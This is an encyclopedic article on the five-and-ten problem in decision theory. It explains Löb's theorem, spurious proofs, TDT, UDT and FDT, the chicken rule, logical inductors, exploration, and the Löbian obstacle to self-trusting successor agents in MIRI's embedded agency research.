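# The Five-and-Ten Problem in MIRI's Embedded Agency Agenda

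## The five-and-ten problem and the theorem behind it

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory about agents that can reason about themselves. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It knows everything about the situation, including its own source code. It should take the $10, but an agent programmed in one natural-looking way takes the $5, because it has found a valid proof of the sentence "if I take the $10, I get $0".

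Most people now know the puzzle in the form given in *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019), which cites earlier versions by Benja Fallenstein from 2013 and by Garrabrant from 2017. Demski and Garrabrant both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where most of the research on the problem took place. They open the decision-theory part of their four-part research agenda with the puzzle, and they introduce two characters to set it up.

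Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so he can treat the game as a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

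Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning she lives inside the world she acts on. Her action is a fact about that world, and she can investigate it like any other. If she is a program running fixed code, her choice can be calculated from that code. Alexei can ask what each button would do, but Emmy will only ever press one button, and if she studies her own code closely enough, she may find out which one before she presses it.

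That knowledge already breaks the most common recipe for choosing. A standard Bayesian agent rates an action by the payoff it expects *given* that it takes the action, and it computes the conditional probability of an outcome B given an action A as

Pr(B | A) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(A).

If the agent is certain that it will not do A, then Pr(A) and Pr(A and B) are both 0, and the formula returns 0/0. A textbook Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knew its own deterministic code, it would therefore get 0/0 for every action except the one it was going to take, and it would have nothing to compare that action with.

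If the agent is never perfectly certain of its own action, the fraction stays defined, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this does nothing to make the resulting number sensible. In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the post that first carried this part of the survey, Garrabrant added that the doubt needs a basis. If the agent never takes the other bill, the doubt is unjustified. If it sometimes does, the designer has added random exploration, which is a different proposal with its own problems.

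### Löb's theorem

The more serious failure comes from logic. Kurt Gödel showed how to encode the proofs of a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, as numbers, so that arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs. The arithmetical sentence □P is true exactly when some number encodes a proof of P in the system. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) stresses the easily missed distinction between "Peano arithmetic proves P", which is a statement people make about the system from outside, and □P, which is a sentence the system can use as a line in a proof.

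Now consider □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true". Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic will accept this for every P, and it is tempting to suppose that the system can prove it for every P too. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do so only where it can already prove P:

□(□P → P) → □P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is "0 = 1". If arithmetic could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which amounts to proving its own consistency, then it could prove 0 = 1.

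The proof of Löb's theorem starts with a sentence S, constructed by Gödel's methods, that is provably equivalent to "□S → P", or "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that S is provable. Then "□S → P" is provable, and so is □S, because the system can prove that any sentence it proves is provable. Together, these make P provable. This establishes □S → □P, and since the theorem assumes a proof of □P → P, it follows that □S → P. This is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S. It can therefore prove □S, and from □S it gets P.

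Löb's theorem appeared so often in MIRI's papers that Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to explain why. In the short answer quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), he says the theorem shows the basic form of the self-reference that arises when a program counts its own future actions among the facts about the world. The theorem also lies behind the Löbian obstacle, a separate problem about trusting a successor.

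### A program that proves its way to the $5

Demski and Garrabrant's example is a proof-based agent, a program that chooses its action by searching for proofs about what its actions lead to. Such agents had a longer history in decision theory, but this one is about as simple as they come. In outline, the agent A and the universe U are:

```
A():
    search for proofs, up to some limit, of sentences of the form
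        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        with x and y drawn from 0, 5, 10
    if the search finds one with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                           return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

Each program can refer to the other's code by quining, a standard trick that lets a program contain its own text. The universe pays out whatever the agent picks. The agent takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Since the $5 does not pay more, one would expect the search to find no such proof.

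Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Assume for now that the search is long enough to find any proof that exists. Then:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search finds a proof of P, or some other proof with x > y before it. Either way it returns 5.
3. So A() = 5, and by the universe's code U() = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. A() = 10 is false. In classical logic an "if... then" with a false first part is true whatever follows, so the second half of P is true too.
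5. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing beyond the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out itself. It proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Without step 6, there would be two coherent accounts of this program. In one, P has no proof, the agent takes the $10, and P is false because the $10 pays 10. In the other, P has a proof, the agent takes the $5, and P is true. The first seems more intuitive, but Löb's theorem rules it out. This intuition seems widespread, judging by a closely related case in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). FairBot is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off if both cooperated. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that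 its opponent will cooperate with it. With a large enough search limit, two copies of FairBot cooperate, by the same loop that leads Emmy to take the $5, although it looks as if both searches would run out and both copies would defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, without giving hints, and none of them got it right at first.

Nothing in the derivation is false. Given that the agent takes the $5, the sentences "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 1,000,000" are all logically true. The mistake is in the agent's design, which treats these sentences as information about what *would* happen if the agent took the $10. A logical "if... then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Once the first part is known to be false, the sentence gives no information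 about the second.

The agent needs an awkward kind of counterfactual, called a logical counterfactual. Someone asking what would have happened if it had rained can imagine a world with different weather. But the output of a fixed program is a mathematical fact, so imagining that A() returns 10 when it returns 5 is more like imagining that 7 is even. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover such cases.

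"Embedded Agency" calls the agent's proof of P a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but P is true only because the proof stops the agent from taking the action that P makes look bad. Agents that estimate payoffs without proving anything can make the same mistake, which the paper calls a spurious counterfactual. An agent that rates an action too low does not take it, and so may never see the evidence that would correct the rating. Giving the program above more time to search does not help, since it only makes the program more certain to find the proof.

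The derivation depends on the agent's reasoning about its own code. According to a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post with a proposed solution, step 5 fails if the proof system lacks the agent's source code as an axiom, because the agent can then no longer work out that a proof of P would make it take the $5. But this remedy separates the agent from the world again, which makes it like Alexei instead of Emmy.

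### Which proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". Their program acts on a proof only when the proof favours the $5, and otherwise takes the $10 by default. The universe's code also allows a direct proof that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 10, but the program does not act on it. An agent that instead acts on proofs favouring the $10 and defaults to the $5 takes the $10.

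A more even-handed agent would search for proofs that assign a payoff to each action, stop at the first one that gives the actions different payoffs, and take the action with the higher payoff. Its choice then depends on the order in which it finds the proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it does well in the simple case because the proof of the correct payoffs is very short.

This luck may not last, because spurious proofs can also be short, and according to Demski and Garrabrant they get only slightly longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. The two give no worked example, but suppose the line that pays out on the $10 were replaced with a long calculation that provably ends in the same 10. An honest proof would have to work through that calculation, while a spurious proof would only have to show that the agent takes the $5 and that the $5 pays 5. The clause about the $10 would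 then follow vacuously, because the agent doesn't take the $10.

The claim that the even-handed agent would take the $5 there is less certain than the result for the original program. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another forum post, objects to the step from "P is provable" to "the agent takes the $5". An agent that stops at the first relevant proof might find a contrary proof earlier, and to complete the loop it would have to prove that it will not. This objection does not apply to the program in *Embedded Agency*, because contrary proofs have no effect on it, but it is a fair objection to the even-handed version. A reply under the post defends the problem by arguing that it is not specific to any algorithm and concerns how an agent should interpret its own reasoning in the case where it ends up with the $5.

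### Searches that stop

Real programs cannot search forever, and with a limit on the search, step 2 no longer follows. P might have a proof too long for the agent to reach, in which case the agent would default to the $10. The argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch supplied in 2016. In what follows, □ₖP means "P has a proof of at most k characters". The case needed here concerns a sentence P(k) with a number k in it. If the system proves, for every k, that □ₖP(k) → P(k), then P(k) holds for every k above some threshold, and the system can prove this too.

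A single general proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing k down, which takes about log k symbols. The search limit k grows much faster than log k, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough. For every such k, a five-and-ten agent with a limit of k characters finds its spurious proof and takes the $5.

Critch's argument relied on an estimate of how much longer a proof becomes when the system verifies it from within. He thought it reasonable to expect the new length to be proportional to the original. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced this estimate with a theorem for one concrete system, an extension of Peano arithmetic. They proved that the new length is bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in the original length, which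 is more than enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are tiny compared with k. They wrote the whole development in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and this bound took up about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines.

Duclaux and colleagues found a problem similar to the spurious proof in DIMCID, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Earlier work described DIMCID as cooperating with an opponent that always cooperates, but they proved that, with a large enough search limit, it defects against every opponent. If DIMCID finds a proof of the sentence, it defects. This makes the "if" part false, so the sentence is true whatever the opponent does.

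Nobody has worked out how large "large enough" is. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P must be, given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. An upper bound with explicit constants would show how much searching an agent can do before the Löbian argument takes effect. Levine suggests starting with bounded proof searches for specific pairs of FairBot-like programs in a weak system, and tabulating the smallest limit at which each pair cooperates.

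Another gap concerns proofs that a search will fail. The even-handed agent needs such proofs to rule out an earlier contrary proof, but they can be longer than the search itself allows. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that it will defect, and otherwise defects. Its search must fail, since a successful one would prove something false, so the program defects. If the system could always prove within the same k symbols that a failed search fails, it would have a proof within the limit that the program defects, and the search would have succeeded after all.

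It is unknown how long such a certificate must be. A proof that some sentence has no short proof also proves that there is no comparably short contradiction, because everything follows from a contradiction. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) sets out the known bounds, which go back to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák. The shortest proof that there is no contradiction within n symbols has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero, and at most a polynomial number in n. Whether about n symbols are enough is an open question, so it is also open whether an even-handed agent can, by this route, fit the proof that would make it take the $5 within its own search limit.

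## From timeless to functional decision theory, 2009 to 2017

Researchers at MIRI and on the forum LessWrong found they needed logical counterfactuals while working on a different puzzle, a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Two identical deterministic programs play once, each knowing that the other is identical. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give each program 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

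Causal decision theory, the standard view in academic philosophy, rates an action by what it would cause. Neither program's move causes the other's, so an agent following this theory treats the chance that its twin cooperates as a fixed number p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. The twin does the same, and each gets 1. Many decision theorists accept this as the rational result. Soares and Fallenstein object that the calculation relies on outcomes that cannot happen, in which two copies of one program return different answers. If the agent instead compares the possible outputs of the shared program, it finds that both players get 2 if the program returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", so it cooperates.

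Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT) all build on the idea that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. But a deterministic program has only one output, so the agent needs a logical counterfactual for every other option, just as Emmy needs one for the bill she will not take.

### TDT and UDT

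Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, outlined TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (August 2009). He started from the causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To work out what would follow if an event were different, one cuts the arrows leading into it, sets it to the new value and follows the arrows leading out. Causal decision theorists apply this procedure to the agent's physical act, whereas Yudkowsky applies it to the output of the computation behind the act.

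He argues for giving computations their own place in the graph with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who has inspected both machines completely, but has not done the multiplication, does not know what either will display. On seeing 56,088 on Mars, this person will expect 56,088 on Venus. The usual rules for causal graphs imply that the two uncertainties should be independent, because the observer already knows everything about the machines' common causes. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs a further node for the result of the abstract calculation, with arrows to both displays. An agent's decision gets a node of the same kind, and the agent picks the action A that maximises

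Σ U(O) · P(O would result if this computation returned A),

where the sum runs over outcomes O and U(O) is the value of each.

Cutting the arrows also avoids an early relative of the five-and-ten problem, due to Gary Drescher. Action A1 is worth 1, A2 is worth 2, and so on. After rating A7 at 7, the agent considers A6 and reasons: "I maximise utility, so if I chose A6, it would have to be worth at least 7." *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) answers that a TDT agent cannot draw this inference, because it has cut the link between its output and the reasons for that output. This works if someone supplies the right graph. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no full account of how to build one, especially where some computations reason about others without running them.

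Wei Dai had posted the first version of UDT six days before Yudkowsky's outline. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers an agent with source code S that receives an input X and must return an output Y. The agent cares about a list of programs P1, P2 and so on, each a possible description of the world, and any of them may run S somewhere inside it. An execution history E1 records everything that happens when P1 runs, and likewise for the others. UDT 1.0 returns the Y that maximises

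Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).

The sum runs over all combinations of histories, and P_Y gives the probability of each combination if S returns Y on input X.

Dai's agent does not update on what it sees, which gives the theory its name. His example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it has nothing to gain by paying. Dai's agent still gives the tails case its original weight. If it starts with $100 and the predictor is perfect, paying leaves it with $5,050 on average and refusing leaves it with $100, so it pays. Dai later revised the theory to choose a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs before looking at any input. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*,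 the agent picks the f with the highest

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

and then returns f(X).

The hard part is obtaining P_Y. Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply it, and listed how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. TDT similarly assumes that its graph is given.

### Slepnev's agent and the self-fulfilling proof

Vladimir Slepnev replaced mathematical intuition with proof. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010), a program world() calls a program agent() and returns a payoff, and the agent can read the code of both. The agent searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u", then takes the action with the highest u it has found.

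Slepnev tries this on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it foresees that the agent will not also take a second box containing $1,000. If world() calls agent() to make the prediction, short proofs show that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

The agent reasons from a false premise about every action it does not take, but Slepnev explained why this does no harm. If the agent derived a contradiction from "agent() = 2", it could also prove that action 2 yields an enormous payoff, since anything follows from a contradiction. It would then take action 2, making the premise true and arithmetic inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent never proves that its other actions are impossible.

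The argument depends on the agent considering every payoff it can prove and taking the largest. A comment under the post pointed out that an agent can choose the worse action even when the statements it relies on are true. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, and the agent relies on a module that assigns probabilities to statements. If the module assigns 99% to both "action 1 implies 1" and "action 2 implies 5", the agent takes action 2, which makes both statements true.

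*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) credits Fallenstein with first noticing that valid proofs could cause the same failure, and gives a program in which they do. The agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A second program, Q, searches for a proof of "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5", and gives the agent any proof it finds. Any such proof would make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem Q finds one, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

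Q is designed to cause the failure, but Slepnev warned that an agent could also acquire a bad proof searcher by accident. A searcher that favours actions with short proofs may go wrong, like the even-handed agent, when a long calculation precedes the payment of 10. If the long calculation ends in 0 instead, the agent may take the correct action because of a spurious proof.

The origin of the puzzle's name is unclear. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) treats the name as established and links to a comment under Yudkowsky's 2009 outline of TDT. This suggests that the label, or at least the example, goes back to that discussion. Fallenstein applies the name to the rule "prove a payoff for every action, then take the highest", and credits Slepnev with the concrete example of its failure. LessWrong's wiki entry, *5-and-10*, doesn't explain where the name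 came from, but gives two informal versions of the problem. One is Drescher's argument, put in terms of money: "I maximise money, so if I choose the $5, it must be worth more." In the other, the agent proves that it will never choose the $5, infers that choosing it would yield any sum whatever, and so chooses it. An agent whose proof system proves only truths cannot do this, and the standard remedy for spurious proofs relies on that fact.

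### Playing chicken with the universe

The remedy is the chicken rule, which Benson-Tilsen (2014) credits to Vladimir Nesov in *UDT with Known Search Order*. Before considering any payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether there is a proof that it will *not* take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action at once.

Suppose the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If it proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would find the proof and take the $10, making the proved statement false. So no such proof exists. The agent therefore never has to act on the rule, but having it keeps the agent's choice from being provable in advance.

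This blocks the spurious proof because the system can also prove the actual payoff, "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", from the universe's code. If it also proved "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", it could combine the two to conclude that A() is not 10, which it cannot prove. The Löbian derivation fails at the step inferring that a proof of P would make the agent take the $5, because with the rule in place such a proof would make it take the $10.

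Benson-Tilsen asked whether a less peculiar fix would work. His agents have an oracle that tells them whether any given statement is provable. For each action, they try the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove the action yields. Suppose one such agent tries 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5. If the system proved that the agent does not take the $10, it would also prove, vacuously, every claim about what taking the $10 yields, so the agent would keep 0 for the $10 and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, the system does prove that the agent does not take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

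An agent can instead start its proof search from the highest possible payoff for both actions. A proof that it does not take the $10 would then imply that taking the $10 yields the highest payoff, so the agent would take it. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so soundness rules the proof out. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for agents of this type, starting from the top is the only search order that guarantees the best available payoff in every case. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein's version of proof-based UDT also works down from the best outcome, so it doesn't need a separate chicken rule.

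Benson-Tilsen wrote that an agent following the rule sabotages its own self-knowledge, and he could not say whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to probabilities. The obvious analogue is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this might raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

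The rule also protects only an agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using their algorithm to find the best output for a different program, one that always returns "Low", when "High" yields 3, "Medium" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. The algorithm can prove that this program never returns "Medium". It can therefore prove that if the program returns "Medium", the payoff is 3, and it may recommend "Medium". The rule stops a particular bad inference, but the agent still treats a logical "if… then" as a claim about what would happen. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that this was the right way to formalise counterfactuals.

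### What FDT asks an agent to suppose

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) recast the shared idea in terms of mathematical functions and argued for it against causal decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) explains the difference with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because doing so yields the million and the extra thousand. An FDT agent asks what would be true if FDT recommended taking both. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the large box empty, so the agent takes only the large box, even though it can see that the box is full.

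The agent thus has to suppose that a function returns a different answer for a given input than it actually does. Schwarz writes that Yudkowsky and Soares openly say this means supposing something impossible. They do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under that supposition, and they flag this as the main open question for FDT.

Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, thought this was a serious omission. Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, where they accept whatever follows, including absurdities. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, then supposing that FDT recommended two boxes would imply that the second box was empty, that it contained a million dollars, and that it contained a round square. The five-and-ten agent has the same problem, but here it arises without any program or proof search.

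He had two further worries about the probabilities. First, an agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, but those axioms imply that the supposition is false, so its beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. Second, it is unclear how much else should change under the supposition, including whether FDT would still return the same answers in all other problems if it returned a different answer in one. Unless that is settled, an agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

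Schwarz asked why the agent has to suppose something impossible. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A here", which is true of some agents and false of others. Emmy would then be imagining a different program in her place. This is coherent, but she would still have to decide whether her twin's program changes along with hers, and her choice in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the answer. There was little disagreement that a theory of logical counterfactuals was missing. Soares and Fallenstein had already written in 2014 that no satisfactory account existed and that it was unclear whether one could.

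### A bet that never loses

Logical inductors gave agents a way to judge their options without proving anything about them. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It works like a market in which computable traders buy and sell contracts on whether statements are true. The prices serve as probabilities, and they adjust so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

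In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) gave the five-and-ten problem to an agent of this kind. The agent faces the choice repeatedly. Each time, it uses the inductor to estimate its expected payoff conditional on taking each bill, and takes the bill with the higher estimate. Garrabrant constructed a logical inductor with which the agent keeps taking the $5, although one would expect it to learn to take the $10.

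In his construction, one trader starts with most of the market's money and spends it all on conditional contracts, which are void if their condition turns out false. It bets on the correct payoff for taking the $5 and on a far too low payoff for taking the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets on the $5 are accurate and the market cancels its bets on the $10 when the agent doesn't take it. It does the same in the next round, and nobody else has enough money to shift the price.

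This worst-case construction shows that being a logical inductor does not guarantee sensible estimates for untaken actions. It does not establish how often a less contrived market would go wrong. A commenter proposed funding other traders to keep the market's probability for each action above some minimum. The reply was that this would not hurt the rich trader, who loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

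Other commenters argued that provability methods already handle the basic case. One noted that agents with a halting oracle do not even need the chicken rule, so the problem seemed to lie in the approximation rather than the ideal. Another proposed an inductor that respects the rules of propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. Since "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" has a very short proof, no trader could then push its price down. This solves the problem as Garrabrant stated it, but the commenter conceded that the simple case was only an illustration. Logical inductors were meant to handle decisions in which the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, and the commenter expected those decisions to require new ideas.

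### Acting at random and acting in character

An agent that learns from experience needs some experience of each action, and ordinary doubt about its hardware does not provide the kind it needs. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines being insane and the bad consequences that would follow, so it goes left. It may never learn what is down the right path.

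An alternative is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent deliberately takes each action with some small probability ε, so that the rich trader's bets on the $10 are sometimes settled. Garrabrant's exploring agent learns to take the $10, except in a proportion of rounds no greater than about ε. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it might then treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action if it is too sure which one it will take, much like the chicken rule.

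Exploration can be disastrous if one of the available actions is, because an agent that makes many decisions will eventually try it. Garrabrant was more concerned that exploration shows what happens when an agent acts out of character, since the same action may have quite different results when others can predict it.

Demski and Garrabrant's example is an epsilon-explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A rare random theft may go well for the guard, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or sees no point in punishing a freak event. The agent learns from this that stealing pays, even though an agent that steals as a matter of policy doesn't get the job.

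Garrabrant turned this into a variant of the five-and-ten problem. The agent still gets the bill it takes, but it also gets a much larger reward if the logical inductor predicts that it will take the $5. It would do best to take the $5 reliably. But when it explores, the prediction is fixed before it randomly picks a bill, and the $10 always pays more. So the agent learns to take the $10 and loses the large reward. For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Its random defections go unpunished, so it defects more often, and the opponent learns to expect this. Exploration, the remedy for the five-and-ten problem, therefore undoes the cooperation that TDT and UDT were meant to secure.

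A predictor strong enough to foresee the exploration would remove this difficulty, but Garrabrant found another. Suppose the agent knows a bit that the predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 whenever the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. But the agent always takes the $10, because when the bit is 0 the reward is not available, and when it is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. A UDT agent would choose its policy using the beliefs it had before it learned the bit. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its beliefs change as it computes. Garrabrant reported that one attempt to supply a prior, the universal inductor, did not work for this purpose.

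## The Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor, 2013 to 2025

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build another agent to carry on its work, has to judge decisions that nobody has made yet. Löb's theorem also makes this difficult, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in a 2013 draft paper. They wanted agents whose decision rule approves building very similar agents with the same goals, which would in turn approve building similar agents. They called this tiling because the pattern repeats like floor tiles.

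*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post that announced the draft, explains why these agents rely on proof. Statistical testing leaves some independent risk of catastrophe with every rewrite. At 0.1% per rewrite, an agent that rewrote itself 1,000 times would have about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, however many rewrites it covers, and a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about it to be useful.

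### Why an agent cannot vouch for its equal

The agent in the draft takes an action a only if it has found a proof of a → G in some system S, where a stands for "the agent takes action a" and G stands for "the agent's goal is achieved". Suppose the agent is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same system and rule.

1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if S proves b → G.
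2. So if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).
3. To conclude that the successor's action will achieve the goal, the agent needs to get from □(b → G) to b → G. It needs a proof of □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves that sentence only if it also proves b → G.

By this route, the agent can approve its successor only if S already proves that each action the successor might take would achieve the goal. The agent would have to do its successor's thinking in advance, which would leave little reason to build one. This violates Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant, who call such reasoning Vingean reflection, compare it to planning a drive through an unfamiliar city, where the driver chooses a route and leaves the details to their future self.

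Adding the missing trust as an axiom would make S inconsistent. If S contained □P → P for every sentence P, where □ means provability in the enlarged system itself, then by Löb's theorem S would prove every P, including 0 = 1. The agent could then prove that any action achieves its goal, so its rule would allow every action.

A simple way around the obstacle is to trust only weaker systems. Level 0 is Peano arithmetic, and each further level adds the axiom that whatever the level below proves is true. An agent at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, which can approve one at level 1, which can approve one at level 0, but the agent at level 0 cannot approve any successor. Starting at a higher level only delays this. Even an agent at an infinite level, above all the finite ones, has to choose a particular lower level for its successor, and any such descent ends after finitely many steps.

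Each step down also reduces mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and every strategy eventually wins. Level 1 can prove this for all hydras, whereas Peano arithmetic can prove it only for each fixed height separately.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to keep the levels from running out. One reverses the order of the tower, so that each system Tₙ has axioms stating that whatever the next system up, Tₙ₊₁, proves is true. The plain version is inconsistent, because adding 1 to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, so T₀'s axioms about T₁ also imply that whatever T₀ itself proves is true. They therefore made each axiom conditional on the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is a standard system of set theory. T₀ can prove this for any particular n but not for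 all n at once, which it would need to do to turn all its proofs into proofs in T₁. This version is consistent, but T₀ also proves that the condition fails for some n, so an agent using it would believe that ZF contains a contradiction.

Their other method adds an unspecified number k to the language, with the axiom that if k is above 0, any statement the system proves is true when k is replaced by k − 1. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the agent can conclude that it is safe for k − 1. From outside the system, k can be arbitrarily large, but it is unclear what k would mean to the agent.

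### Trusting too easily

A tempting shortcut is to call an action acceptable if it is safe, or if the agent can prove that it is acceptable:

Acceptable(x) ↔ Safe(x) or □Acceptable(x).

This definition implies □Acceptable(x) → Acceptable(x), so by Löb's theorem the system proves that every action is acceptable, whether or not it is safe. Although the definition appears to let proofs of safety pass down a chain of agents, a proof that an action is acceptable doesn't show that it is safe.

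Demski and Garrabrant pair the Löbian obstacle with a similar danger, the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is inconsistent, while one that trusts its future self for no reason is usually consistent but may put off a task forever. It has to do the task at some point, but it expects its successor to make sure the task gets done, so it leaves it for tomorrow. The successor reasons the same way. A theory of Vingean reflection has to avoid both failures.

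"Embedded Agency" places this pair under robust delegation, the part of the survey about building a more capable successor that still serves the original agent's goals, and the five-and-ten problem under decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the parts as separate problems. They also see no deep difference between building a successor and keeping one's own goals over time, because an embedded agent's future self is another part of the world to it.

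The two puzzles both depend on a sentence of the form □P → P, but they are logically distinct. In the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove □P → P for the spurious sentence P, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, which the designer does not want. In the Löbian obstacle, P is the statement that a successor's action achieves the goal. The designer wants the agent to have □P → P without first proving P, and Löb's theorem makes this impossible.

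The five-and-ten problem therefore requires an action that the agent doesn't take but can arise without a successor, while the Löbian obstacle requires a successor (or a future self) but can arise without a comparison between actions. The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving what it will do, but doesn't give it a reason to trust anyone else's proofs. Solving the trust problem also wouldn't stop Emmy from taking the $5.

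### Good enough, best and better

In a technical note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein asked why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents escape the five-and-ten problem when Slepnev's do not. The two designs look alike, since both search for proofs about what follows if a program returns a certain value. But Slepnev's agent needs a payoff for every action before it can pick the highest, while Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's needs only a proof of a → G for the action it takes. Since a is then true, the implication cannot hold merely because its "if" part is false.

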